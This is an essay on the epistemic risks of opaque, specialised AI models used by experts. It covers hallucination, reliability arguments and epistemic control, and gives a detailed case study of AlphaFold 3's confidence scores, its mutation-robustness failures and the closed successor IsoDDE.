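# Specialised AI models that their expert users do not understand: risks to knowledge and public trust

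## How experts judge a source, and why some AI models are hard to judge

Developers train or set up specialised AI models for one domain, such as protein structure, weather or clinical record-keeping, and the users are mainly professionals in that domain. Biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins, forecasters to produce weather maps, and doctors to draft notes on a visit. Some of these models beat every earlier method at their task, but users often cannot say what data a result rests on or why the model produced it, and frequently the developers cannot either. Before any of these products existed, philosophers of science were debating when a person may believe the result of a process that nobody can follow. Beisbart (2026) surveys that debate in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is still an open question whether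 people are justified in basing beliefs on an AI model's output and, if so, where the justification comes from.

Professionals have long relied on devices they did not build and on colleagues whose work they cannot redo. A safety officer using a Geiger counter in a laboratory can find out what its readings are based on. A particle of ionising radiation frees an electron as it crosses an electric field in a gas, that electron frees others, and the counter registers the cascade. The officer knows whom a false reading would hurt, can learn when readings become unreliable, such as when the voltage is too low to produce the cascade, and can check the counter against a sample of known activity. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan can similarly ask the radiologist what the finding is based on, whether the case is unusual, and who else could look at it.

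Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, classifies the grounds for this kind of reliance and finds that deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, fits none of them. People trusted thermometers and telescopes before anyone could explain them, because a steady physical process linked their readings to the world, and users could learn by trial where that link held. People trust a computer simulation because its makers know the equations, the numerical method and the conditions under which both apply, and they trust an expert's word because the expert has reasons for it. No physical process links a deep learning model's output to the thing it describes, nobody can state the principles it applies, and scientists do not relate to its workings as they do to a colleague's reasoning. Duede still thinks that relying on such models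 can be justified, but that philosophy lacks an account of how.

### What happens inside a generative model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, developers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this until the error stops falling. Nobody can survey the finished network, even though the training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning class often have to program the procedure themselves.

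Many of the models that professionals now use are generative. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, defines a generative model as one that produces complex data structures by sampling from a distribution learned in training, and that goes beyond the exact examples in its training data. While a classifier might label an X-ray, a generative model produces a whole X-ray, a molecule or a page of text, and any part of that output can be wrong.

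Diffusion models are the most important type in recent science. Developers add varying amounts of random noise to real examples and train a network to remove it. To generate something new, the software starts from noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a finished structure remains. Different starting noise gives a different structure. Language models instead add a small piece of text, feed the result back in, and add the next piece. Both kinds of model sample their output from a learned distribution, so the same request can produce several answers.

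The weights of such a network do not stand for things an expert knows. In a pharmacologist's equation for how a drug leaves the blood, one number is the clearance rate, and a pharmacologist who gets a bad prediction can check that number. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, calls this a local representation, meaning that most elements of the model correspond to some element of the phenomenon. In a deep network the representation is distributed, so many nodes together represent one feature and each node helps represent many features. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry, where specialists used to choose the quantities that a model would work from, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan. Networks now construct their own intermediate quantities, which may match nothing that a psychiatrist has a name for. Even someone who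 can read all the weights cannot tell from them why the network put a patient in one group and not another.

### Opacity is older than machine learning

The standard term for this condition is epistemic opacity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in a 2004 book, and later distinguished a weaker sense from a stronger one in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature the person is. A process can therefore be opaque to a nurse and clear to an engineer, or opaque today and clear next year. Essential opacity is harder to remove, and Humphreys thought that most processes in computational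 science had it, because no human or group of humans can examine every step.

Humphreys was writing about simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a recent case from astronomy that shows how opaque simulations can be even without machine learning. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which links radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, compared its physical models of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven constraints drawn from observation. None of the standard models met all eleven. Two met the other nine when the astronomers set aside the two constraints on how the source varies over time. Six less orthodox models met all eleven at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran the simulations for longer. The collaboration could not tell whether the physics in the models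 was incomplete or one of the constraints was mismeasured, misapplied or badly predicted for numerical reasons.

Scientists studying Sagittarius A\* cannot tell which assumption produces which success or failure, and they might still be unable to tell if they could follow every step of the arithmetic. This problem is slightly different from the one Humphreys describes. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity is too narrow, while agreeing that simulations contain too many computations to follow. For a professional deciding whether to act on an output, the astronomers' kind of ignorance seems more damaging, because it is much harder to manage without knowing what would make the result wrong than without knowing every step.

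### Hallucination, and why more training does not remove it

The errors of generative models also look different from those of older tools. Medical imaging networks have added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone and a lesion to healthy tissue. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, can output neat folds for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. People call such outputs hallucinations, which Rathkopf defines by three conditions. First, the output misrepresents its subject when read the way the field normally reads such outputs. Second, the misrepresentation is unintended, unlike a physicist's frictionless plane. Third, the error arises when the model generates the output and was not already in the training data or the user's input, so a model that repeats a mislabelled training example is wrong but has not hallucinated.

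Rathkopf offers two arguments that developers cannot eliminate this problem through training. The first is that training data contain too little information about the space of possible outputs. There are about 10^130 possible amino-acid sequences of length 100, for example, and no realistic dataset is enough to show which regions of such a large space correspond to anything real. A model meant to go beyond its examples must produce outputs in regions where the data hardly constrain it, and some of those outputs will be wrong.

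The other argument is geometric. Real data tend to lie in clusters or thin sheets within the much larger space of possible data. Photographs of hands, for instance, form separate groups, with gaps between them where no real hand falls. A neural network learns a smooth approximation of this distribution, even where the real one has sharp edges. The approximation therefore extends into the gaps, and samples drawn from there can be hands with six fingers. Anyone can see that mistake, but errors in scientific outputs are harder to spot because these models tend to capture local patterns better than global ones. For example, every part of a weather map can look right while the map as a whole violates a conservation law.

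I would put less weight on the word "inevitable" than on these mechanisms.

Neither argument establishes how often a model will hallucinate, and both are consistent with a model that does so once in a million outputs. They are still a reason not to wait for a version that needs no checking.

One way to reduce hallucinations is to discard outputs that stray from the training data. Rathkopf describes work by Aithal and colleagues, who define hallucinations as outputs that fall where real data have very low probability. Their filter measures how much the model's intermediate predictions vary while it removes noise, and discards the unstable cases. On small synthetic datasets, it removed 95% of the hallucinated samples and kept most of the good ones. Rathkopf objects that scientists use generative models to find things the data did not already contain. An output that falls between known clusters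 may be an error or a discovery, and the filter discards it either way. Outputs should instead be checked against the actual protein or weather, which requires someone to know about proteins or weather independently of the model.

Nor does it help much that an output looks right. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put this in terms of probability. Let T mean that an output is correct and C that it looks convincing. The evidence that a convincing look supplies is the ratio

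$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

Correct outputs nearly always look convincing, so the top of the fraction is close to 1 and the ratio depends mainly on the bottom, which is how often wrong outputs look convincing. Training pushes generative models towards plausible output, which raises that number. In the paper's illustrative figures, an observer imagines that a convincing result is one of a million possibilities, but the model has only about 50 effective options. With Pr(C | T) at 0.9, the observer perceives a ratio of 900,000, while the true ratio is 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best, the true ratio drops to about 3. Sharper images and smoother prose do not raise it. Measuring the bottom number requires running the whole procedure on cases where the target is known to be absent and counting the convincing results.

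Fluency also affects how readers use a model's output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) observes that generated text resembles testimony, and that users adopt it in their own reasoning even though the models fail unevenly, doing well on one task and badly on a similar one. This creates new opportunities for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence contradicts it. A related hazard is Messeri and Crockett's "illusion of understanding", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

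### Is a good track record enough?

When nobody can follow every step of a process, people can still count how often it has been right. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust*. According to the theory, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, even if the person doesn't understand how the simulation works. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too, whereas a good espresso from a bad machine is luck.

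Durán and Formanek wanted to avoid a sceptical conclusion about computational science. If justified belief required someone to survey every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the field's results. Their critics sometimes overlook that they ask for more than a record of past successes. They list four sources of reliability: verification of the code and validation against measurements, agreement among differently built models, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger. A scientist who cites one of these sources must also have reasons to think it reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In a later chapter, Durán extends the theory to machine learning with a wide class of "reliability indicators", from formal methods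 to the habits of research communities.

Duede objects to judging a model by its tally of correct results, which means relying on what Duede calls "brute inductive considerations" and Rathkopf shortens to "brute inductivism". Duede gives two reasons why a high score on unseen test data is not enough. First, developers can train many networks that score equally well on the same test but behave differently in use, and they cannot tell from the score which kind they have. Second, in many fields unusual events are individually rare but collectively common, so a test set may include many unusual cases and still miss most of those that exist.

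A case unlike those in a model's training data is called out-of-distribution, and the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on such a case. Doboszewski and Elder give an example from cosmology. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes, and it could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in that galaxy's universe to within about 10%. When they trained it on galaxies from one family of simulations and tested it on galaxies from another, it failed, and it also failed when they swapped the two families. Because the network is opaque, it was hard to tell what it had learned from one family that did not apply to the other.

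Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs in a year, of which 9,800 are routine and 200 are novel. It errs on 1% of the routine outputs and 40% of the novel ones. An auditor checks 100 randomly chosen outputs.

| | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Expected in the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 9,800 | 1% | 98 | 98 outputs, 0.98 errors |
| Novel | 200 | 40% | 80 | 2 outputs, 0.8 errors |
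| All | 10,000 | 1.78% | 178 | 100 outputs, 1.78 errors |

The overall error rate is 1.78%, which most professions would welcome. The audit includes about two novel outputs on average. Roughly one audit in eight includes none, and in about 45% of audits the auditor sees no error on a novel output. Novel outputs make up only 2% of the total but account for 45% of the errors. They are also probably the reason the user wanted the model, since a specialist can often handle a routine case unaided. The overall error rate can fall while the model gets worse at novel cases. If a new version halves the routine error rate to 0.5% but raises the novel error rate to 60%, total errors fall from 178 to 169 per 10,000 outputs.

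An auditor who drew 50 outputs from each group would expect to find 20 errors among the novel ones, enough to reveal the problem. But someone would first have to sort the outputs into those groups, which requires some idea of what the training data contained.

### Keeping control of the result

Humphreys took opacity to mean that computation pushes people away from the centre of science. Ratti restates this as a loss of epistemic control. Scientists have this control over a tool when two conditions hold. *Tracking* holds when the tool's behaviour responds to the field's standards, and *tracing* holds when at least one scientist can follow, in the field's own terms, how the tool produced its result. The polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists can check each step against accepted benchmarks. A neural network that sorts scans into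 cancer and non-cancer by some non-medical mark on the image does not meet the tracking condition, but its users may not notice because it can still have an excellent score.

Ratti argues that Humphreys overstated the loss. How much opacity matters depends on the goal. In cancer genomics, researchers cannot turn a large network into an explanation of how a tumour develops, but they can use it to sort tumours into types and compare the types with clinical and laboratory measures. People also choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, including whether a missed tumour counts as worse than a false alarm. They therefore keep partial control, but the tools also influence the research, and a field whose best tools classify and predict may gradually put less effort into explaining.

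This is persuasive for researchers who build their own models, but less so for a clinician whose hospital bought one. Ratti's tracing condition requires only that one or more scientists can follow the process, so a profession could have control that most of its members lack.

Another reply to the worry about opacity is that scientists need not trust a model if they test its output. Duede (2022) argues that an opaque model can lead scientists to justified breakthroughs, provided that it helps them find a hypothesis and other evidence supports that hypothesis. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive that fits this argument. Volunteers, 11,482 in all, marked 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and a team used these to train an opaque classifier. The classifier flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third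 of the candidates went unconfirmed, but this did little harm because an expert could check each image.

Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for trusting a model when nobody can check every output. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and the developers should keep track of biases their choices introduce. The method should first succeed in a domain that scientists have already explored by other means. Beyond that domain, scientists should trust its results only to the extent that independent methods agree with them.

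Rathkopf similarly argues that experts should judge the whole workflow around the model: the checks that remove bad outputs, the scores that flag doubtful parts, and the rules for what anyone may infer from the rest. A workflow can be reliable even if its model still hallucinates. Some workflows, such as the one around AlphaFold 3, filter or flag suspect outputs. Others, such as the one around the weather model SEEDS, base a forecast on many generated maps, so one bad map has little effect.

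Rathkopf uses this to answer Ramón Alvarado, who holds that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a method fails, and that scientists generally cannot know this about deep networks. Rathkopf replies that scientists need to know the conditions under which errors occur, and enough about the subject to catch or discount them, but do not need to trace an error to its source.

That last requirement matters most. Rathkopf accepts that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow without mature knowledge of the subject. Scientists can write a rule against overlapping atoms because chemists established long ago that atoms do not overlap that way. They have fewer such rules for a kind of molecule or storm that nobody has studied. In the invented audit, a filter that catches most of the 98 routine errors would help, but the user's safety depends on whether it also works on the 200 novel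 outputs, where scientists have the least prior knowledge to build it from.

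## Protein structures: AlphaFold 3 and its successors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists find these shapes by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 250,000 structures. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive and released it in 2021. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and in a blind competition its predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments.

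AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. DeepMind built it with its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, to predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including possible drugs. Rathkopf uses it as one example of how a workflow can be reliable even though the model hallucinates, because scores and filters flag the doubtful parts of its predictions. Researchers have since tested how well those scores work on unusual inputs.

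### From sequence to coordinates

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. A user enters the sequences of the proteins, DNA or RNA involved, and a line of text encoding the chemical structure of each small molecule, or ligand. The software searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up with the user's sequence. The alignment gives clues about shape, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together as the protein evolves. A network then builds a table describing how each pair of components relates, and a final stage uses the table to predict the position of every atom.

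The final stage of AlphaFold 2 was specific to amino acids. It placed each one as a unit and set the angles of its side chain, and the developers had to penalise chemically impossible results during training. That design is awkward for arbitrary drug molecules, so AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion, in which the network learns to remove noise added to the positions of the atoms. The network has to get the bonds and neighbouring atoms right when there is little noise to remove, and the overall arrangement right when there is a lot.

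The disadvantage of diffusion is that every sample has sharp local geometry, even where the network has little basis for placing the atoms. Many proteins have disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 can therefore hallucinate neat folds in them. AlphaFold 2 drew these stretches as long, loose ribbons that a biologist could recognise at a glance.

Experimental structures do little to correct these hallucinations because they usually leave disordered stretches blank. The developers added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the training data. Those predictions show disordered stretches as long loops, and training on them greatly reduced the hallucinations. Most of the remaining hallucinated regions get very low confidence scores. AlphaFold 3's treatment of disorder comes partly from an older model's output, so it presumably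 includes some of that model's mistakes.

Abramson and colleagues list other limits. The model got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases in a benchmark of protein–ligand structures, producing the mirror image of part of the molecule. It sometimes predicts overlapping atoms. It also predicts a single static shape, although many proteins move. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is bound, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

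### What the confidence scores measure

Biologists most often use the pLDDT score, which runs from 0 to 100. It estimates how well the predicted local structure would agree with an experimental one, according to *pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). To produce the score, the developers had AlphaFold 3 generate complete structures during training, measured the errors against the real structures, and trained a separate part of the network to predict those errors. The score is therefore another learned prediction, made from the same internal table as the structure.

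Biologists generally treat the parts of a predicted structure with a pLDDT above 90 as very reliable. Between 70 and 90, they expect the protein's backbone to be right and some side chains to be misplaced. They distrust parts that score below 70, and often read a score below 50 as a sign of disorder. Crystallographers use the high-scoring parts as a first guess when they work out a structure from X-ray data, then check that guess against the data.

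Two parts of a protein can each have a high pLDDT and still be in the wrong place relative to each other. Other scores cover this: pTM estimates the accuracy of the whole arrangement, and ipTM that of the interfaces between molecules. By default the software produces 25 candidate structures and puts the one with the highest ranking score first. EMBL-EBI gives the formula:

$$\text{ranking score} = 0.8\,\text{ipTM} + 0.2\,\text{pTM} + 0.5\,\text{disorder} - 100\,\text{clash}$$

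Here ipTM and pTM range from 0 to 1, disorder is the fraction of the structure that is disordered, and clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. A candidate with an ipTM of 0.80, a pTM of 0.85 and 10% disorder scores 0.86. With a serious clash, it would score about −99 and drop to the bottom of the list. The clash term is an external filter based on established chemistry, whereas the ipTM and pTM terms are the model's own estimates.

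These estimates do contain information about accuracy. *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions* (Genz, 2025) compared several scores on 223 pairs of proteins with known structures and found that ipTM was among the best at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Abramson and colleagues also found that confidence tracked accuracy on structures released after their training data ended, but they did not exclude structures that resembled the training data, so their result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar proteins.

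### Destroying the binding site

On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands correctly without any information about where they bind, compared with 38% for the best earlier deep learning method. A placement counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of their experimental positions. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such results reflect the physics of binding or patterns in the training data. They tested four co-folding models, which predict a protein and its ligand together: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

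Their main example is CDK2, an enzyme involved in cell division, bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2's pocket help hold it there. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove whatever was holding ATP. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily ring should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with a very dissimilar one, for example a large one in place of a small one. The team also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

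| Change to the pocket | Where the models put ATP | Time bound in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | In the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms from the true position | 61% |
| All glycine | In the pocket, in the same binding mode | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | Wholly inside for two models, shifted but still drawn to the pocket for the others | 0% |
| Dissimilar amino acids | In the pocket, with little change | 0% |

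The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP still binds 42% of the time in the simulation. It keeps some contacts with the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way into the pocket. The other two results are much stronger evidence. A pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for ATP, and several of the predictions contain overlapping atoms as a result.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised that complex. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, paired with an inhibitor. None of the models had been trained on this combination. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the inhibitor correctly even in the unmutated protein. The other three models placed it correctly, then kept it in nearly the same position through all the mutations.

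They then ran AlphaFold 3 on mutated versions of 285 protein–ligand complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position, depending on the type of mutation. The figure for unmutated proteins was 78% rather than 100% because AlphaFold 3 misplaces some ligands even without mutations. Disrupting the binding site therefore eliminated only a third to a half of the original placements, and a high confidence score did little to identify the wrong predictions.

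Changing the ligand instead of the protein gave more varied results. The researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which weaken its hold on an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. In the simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early and AlphaFold 3 too slowly.

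Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the models' predictions change so little when the protein is mutated. After 11 amino acids in a long chain are changed, a database search still finds the same relatives, so the network receives almost the same alignment as before. None of the properties they tested, including the protein family, the number of similar training examples and the size of the ligand, predicted which complexes are prone to this failure. Users therefore can't rely on these properties to tell them in advance when to distrust a prediction.

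### Mutating the whole protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) extended this kind of test to whole proteins in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins whose structures appeared after AlphaFold 3's training data ended. They chose harmful replacements, such as a large water-loving amino acid in place of a small oily one.

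The predictions changed little. On average, the predicted overall fold of single-chain proteins stayed the same even with 40% of their amino acids replaced. The mean ranking score was 0.73 at 5% mutation and 0.62 at 20%, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence. Predicted contacts between chains changed more, and about half no longer matched at 20% mutation.

"Matched" means that the prediction agreed with AlphaFold 3's earlier prediction for the unmutated protein. Nobody made the mutants in a laboratory. The study shows that the predicted shape barely changes when the protein is mutated, and the authors infer that this must be wrong because real proteins could not keep their shape after such changes. That is very likely true at 40% and much less certain at 5%. Their test on 15 proteins that switch between folds is more informative, because earlier experiments had identified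 regions where changes cause the switch. When the researchers mutated those regions, the predicted shapes still mostly stayed the same.

Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, did compare predictions with experiments. They collected crystal structures for 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a version with one amino acid changed. Two crystal structures of the same protein always differ slightly, so they measured each mutation's effect as a ratio:

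$$\tilde{D} = \frac{\text{average difference between mutant and normal structures}}{\text{average difference between repeat structures of the normal protein}}$$

A ratio of about 1 means that the mutation changed the structure no more than ordinary variation would, and a large share of the mutations had a ratio near 1. Across the whole set, the correlation between AlphaFold 3's predicted effect at the mutated site and the real effect was about 0.55. For mutations that strongly changed the structure, it fell to about 0.2. Keeping only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not improve the correlation.

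These results suggest that AlphaFold 3 is often right about single mutations because most of them have little effect. Someone studying a genetic disease is likely to care about the mutations that have a large effect. The overall correlation hides how poorly the model may do on those, much as an overall error rate can hide a high one on novel cases.

Feldman and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores identify the best candidate structure, this time using experimental structures for comparison. They had AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 produce five candidates for each of 100 unfamiliar proteins. AlphaFold 3's top-ranked candidate was the most accurate about 25% of the time, and AlphaFold 2's at most 35%. Picking at random would find the best one 20% of the time. Because the five candidates are usually almost identical, AlphaFold 3's wrong choices lowered accuracy by only 0.01 on average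 on a scale from 0 to 1, though by 0.17 in the worst case.

Ranking matters more when the candidates differ. Antibodies are a good example, because their binding loops vary so much that there are few evolutionary clues about what they attach to. Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, generated 200 AlphaFold 3 predictions for each of 110 complexes. Interface quality, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.29 for a single prediction, 0.52 for the best of the 200, and only 0.37 for the one with the highest confidence. The model had often produced a good structure, but a user without the experimental structure would not have known which one it was.

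### Success on unpublished structures

AlphaFold 3 did much better in a test that resembles ordinary drug research. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested models against their own unpublished X-ray structures of 551 small molecules bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a possible target for antiviral drugs. Of these structures, 489 were clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A conventional docking program, which fits molecules into a fixed protein structure using approximate physics, placed 40% correctly.

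The models had been trained on Mac1 itself, since public archives held up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier molecules before training ended. But AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on molecules unlike any in its training data as on similar ones, so memorised ligands do not explain the result. This is good evidence that it can generalise to new molecules in a known pocket, which is what chemists need when improving a drug candidate.

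AlphaFold 3 usually failed to predict how the pocket moves when a ligand binds. Some ligands flip a piece of the protein's backbone, and the model predicted this in 4 of 19 cases. Others push a loop about 8 ångströms aside, and it predicted this in none of 20 cases. It still often placed the ligand correctly, which fits the finding by Masters and colleagues that the ligand's predicted position depends surprisingly little on the details of the pocket.

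Kim and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence score is much worse at telling whether a molecule binds at all than at telling correct poses from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect Mac1 pose, the correct one has the higher score about 76% of the time. To test the score on binding, they took 2,340 molecules that laboratories had already tested against three other proteins and measured how often a true binder outscored a non-binder. The figures for AlphaFold 3 were 46%, 56% and 61%, where 50% is chance. The figures for docking were between 71% and 79%, although docking had an advantage because it had been used to select these molecules in the first place.

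A chemist who takes a high pLDDT as a sign that a molecule binds may therefore waste months making useless compounds before tests reveal the mistake. But when a low score leads a team to discard a molecule that would have worked, nobody tests it, so the mistake is never discovered.

Running a second model is only a partial safeguard, because both models may make the same mistakes. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 tended to do so on Mac1, where their errors had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and docking. Durán and Formanek count agreement among differently built models as a source of reliability. By that standard, docking is a better check on AlphaFold 3 than Chai-1 is, even though docking is less accurate.

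AlphaFold 2 has a longer record. Early studies found that docking programs reproduced known binding poses less accurately with its predicted structures than with experimental ones. But Kim and colleagues point out that when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands and tested the results in the laboratory, both yielded similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. Many laboratories have run such experiments since 2021, and these are a better reason to trust AlphaFold 2 on ordinary proteins than any explanation of how it works.

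### Looking inside the network

Some of that explanation is now available. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) recorded AlphaFold 3's internal numbers at four points while it processed 400 proteins. At each point, they trained simple linear models to read off properties such as which amino acids touch. These properties became easier to read at each stage, mostly in the table of pairs. Results were similar for proteins with and without close relatives in the training data, so the network is not merely looking up stored answers.

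However, the network depends heavily on the alignment. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the experimental structure, average accuracy was 0.94 with alignments and 0.54 without them. Ten randomly chosen sequences from related proteins were enough to bring accuracy close to the normal level, but ten near-copies of the protein hardly helped, and neither did sequences from unrelated proteins. The network seems to need examples of how the sequence can vary while the shape stays the same.

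This explains much of the behaviour in the mutation studies. The alignment is evidence about a natural protein's shape, but for a heavily mutated or artificial protein it may describe a natural relative with a different shape. When Feldman and Skolnick removed the alignments, the predictions became sensitive to mutations but also mostly wrong, so ignoring the alignment does not solve the problem.

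They also copied the internal table from an excellent prediction into the processing of other, poorly predicted proteins. The network's estimates of distances within those proteins became far more certain without any new evidence about them. This never happens in normal use, but it shows that the network's certainty depends on an internal pattern that does not always reflect the evidence. In proteins known to switch between two folds, the average pLDDT of the switching regions was 77, compared with 82 elsewhere. The score was correctly lower in the switching regions, but a biologist using the usual threshold of 70 would still have accepted a region with that average score.

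On this evidence, I would call AlphaFold 3 partly opaque. Nobody can trace an individual prediction step by step, but researchers have learned what kind of information the model relies on, and users can check whether their protein has diverse relatives.

### IsoDDE and the problem of access

All of these studies required outsiders to run the model. At first they could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for running it (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Addendum*, 2024). The terms limit the model to non-commercial use, and Fromm and colleagues note that the licence also forbids the kind of modifications they made to AlphaFold 2. Still, anyone with suitable hardware can give the model a mutated protein and see what structure it predicts.

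Nobody outside Isomorphic Labs can do this with AlphaFold 3's most prominent successor, IsoDDE, a drug-design system that the company announced in February and uses in its own research (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–ligand complexes least like the training data, which are the hardest part of the public benchmark Runs N' Poses. It also reports 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions for antibodies, and estimates of binding strength that are more accurate than those from slow physics-based calculations. IsoDDE located a hidden pocket in the protein cereblon using only the protein's sequence, but an experiment had already discovered the pocket, so this was not a prospective test.

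These gains are in the areas where AlphaFold 3 is weak. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, calls IsoDDE a major advance but says "we know nothing of the details." The 27-page technical report gives few details of the method, and the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said there were no plans to reveal it.

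Outside scientists can run their own models on the public benchmarks and compare the scores with those Isomorphic Labs published. They can also check the company's example structures against experiments. But they cannot run the mutation tests on IsoDDE, examine its confidence scores, or see how it handles a protein they choose.

The training data are the most serious gap. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic Labs had tried to obtain private structures from industry, and that nobody outside knows how much these contributed. If the training data included close relatives of the test complexes, the test would be easier than it looks, a flaw researchers call data leakage. There is no evidence that this happened. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because Corso's team is making large gains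 with public data. But outsiders have to take the company's word for how unfamiliar the test cases were. Jaderberg said that the company has other versions of IsoDDE, some for its partners, so the published results may not describe the system a partner uses.

Isomorphic Labs and its partners, which include Eli Lilly and Novartis, pay for most of the model's errors, since any molecule they design must pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before patients can use it. These tests protect patients fairly well, but other scientists learn little about the model from a successful drug, because it doesn't show how many failed predictions came before it.

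### Should models come with a statement of their limits?

Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, propose that developers release each biology model with a statement of its "knowledge boundary", the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which its outputs are reliable. They had AI agents partly in mind, because these agents increasingly run specialised models as tools and current tool descriptions seldom mention where a model fails. The statement would cover five elements of a model's design, and AlphaFold 3 shows why each matters.

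The statement would list the species, types of experiment and conditions in the training data, because these limit what a model can learn. AlphaFold 3's training data consist almost entirely of stable, natural proteins in fixed poses and include few damaged mutants.

*Architecture* determines which relationships the model can capture. This part of the statement would record how much input the model can process at once and the smallest unit it reads. For example, a model that reads DNA in blocks of six letters may obscure a change to a single letter. For AlphaFold 3, the statement could usefully include its dependence on diverse related sequences.

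AlphaFold 3's training scheme determines what it gets better at. It was trained to reproduce one experimental structure for each input, and its training did not specifically reward predicting the difference between a protein and its mutant.

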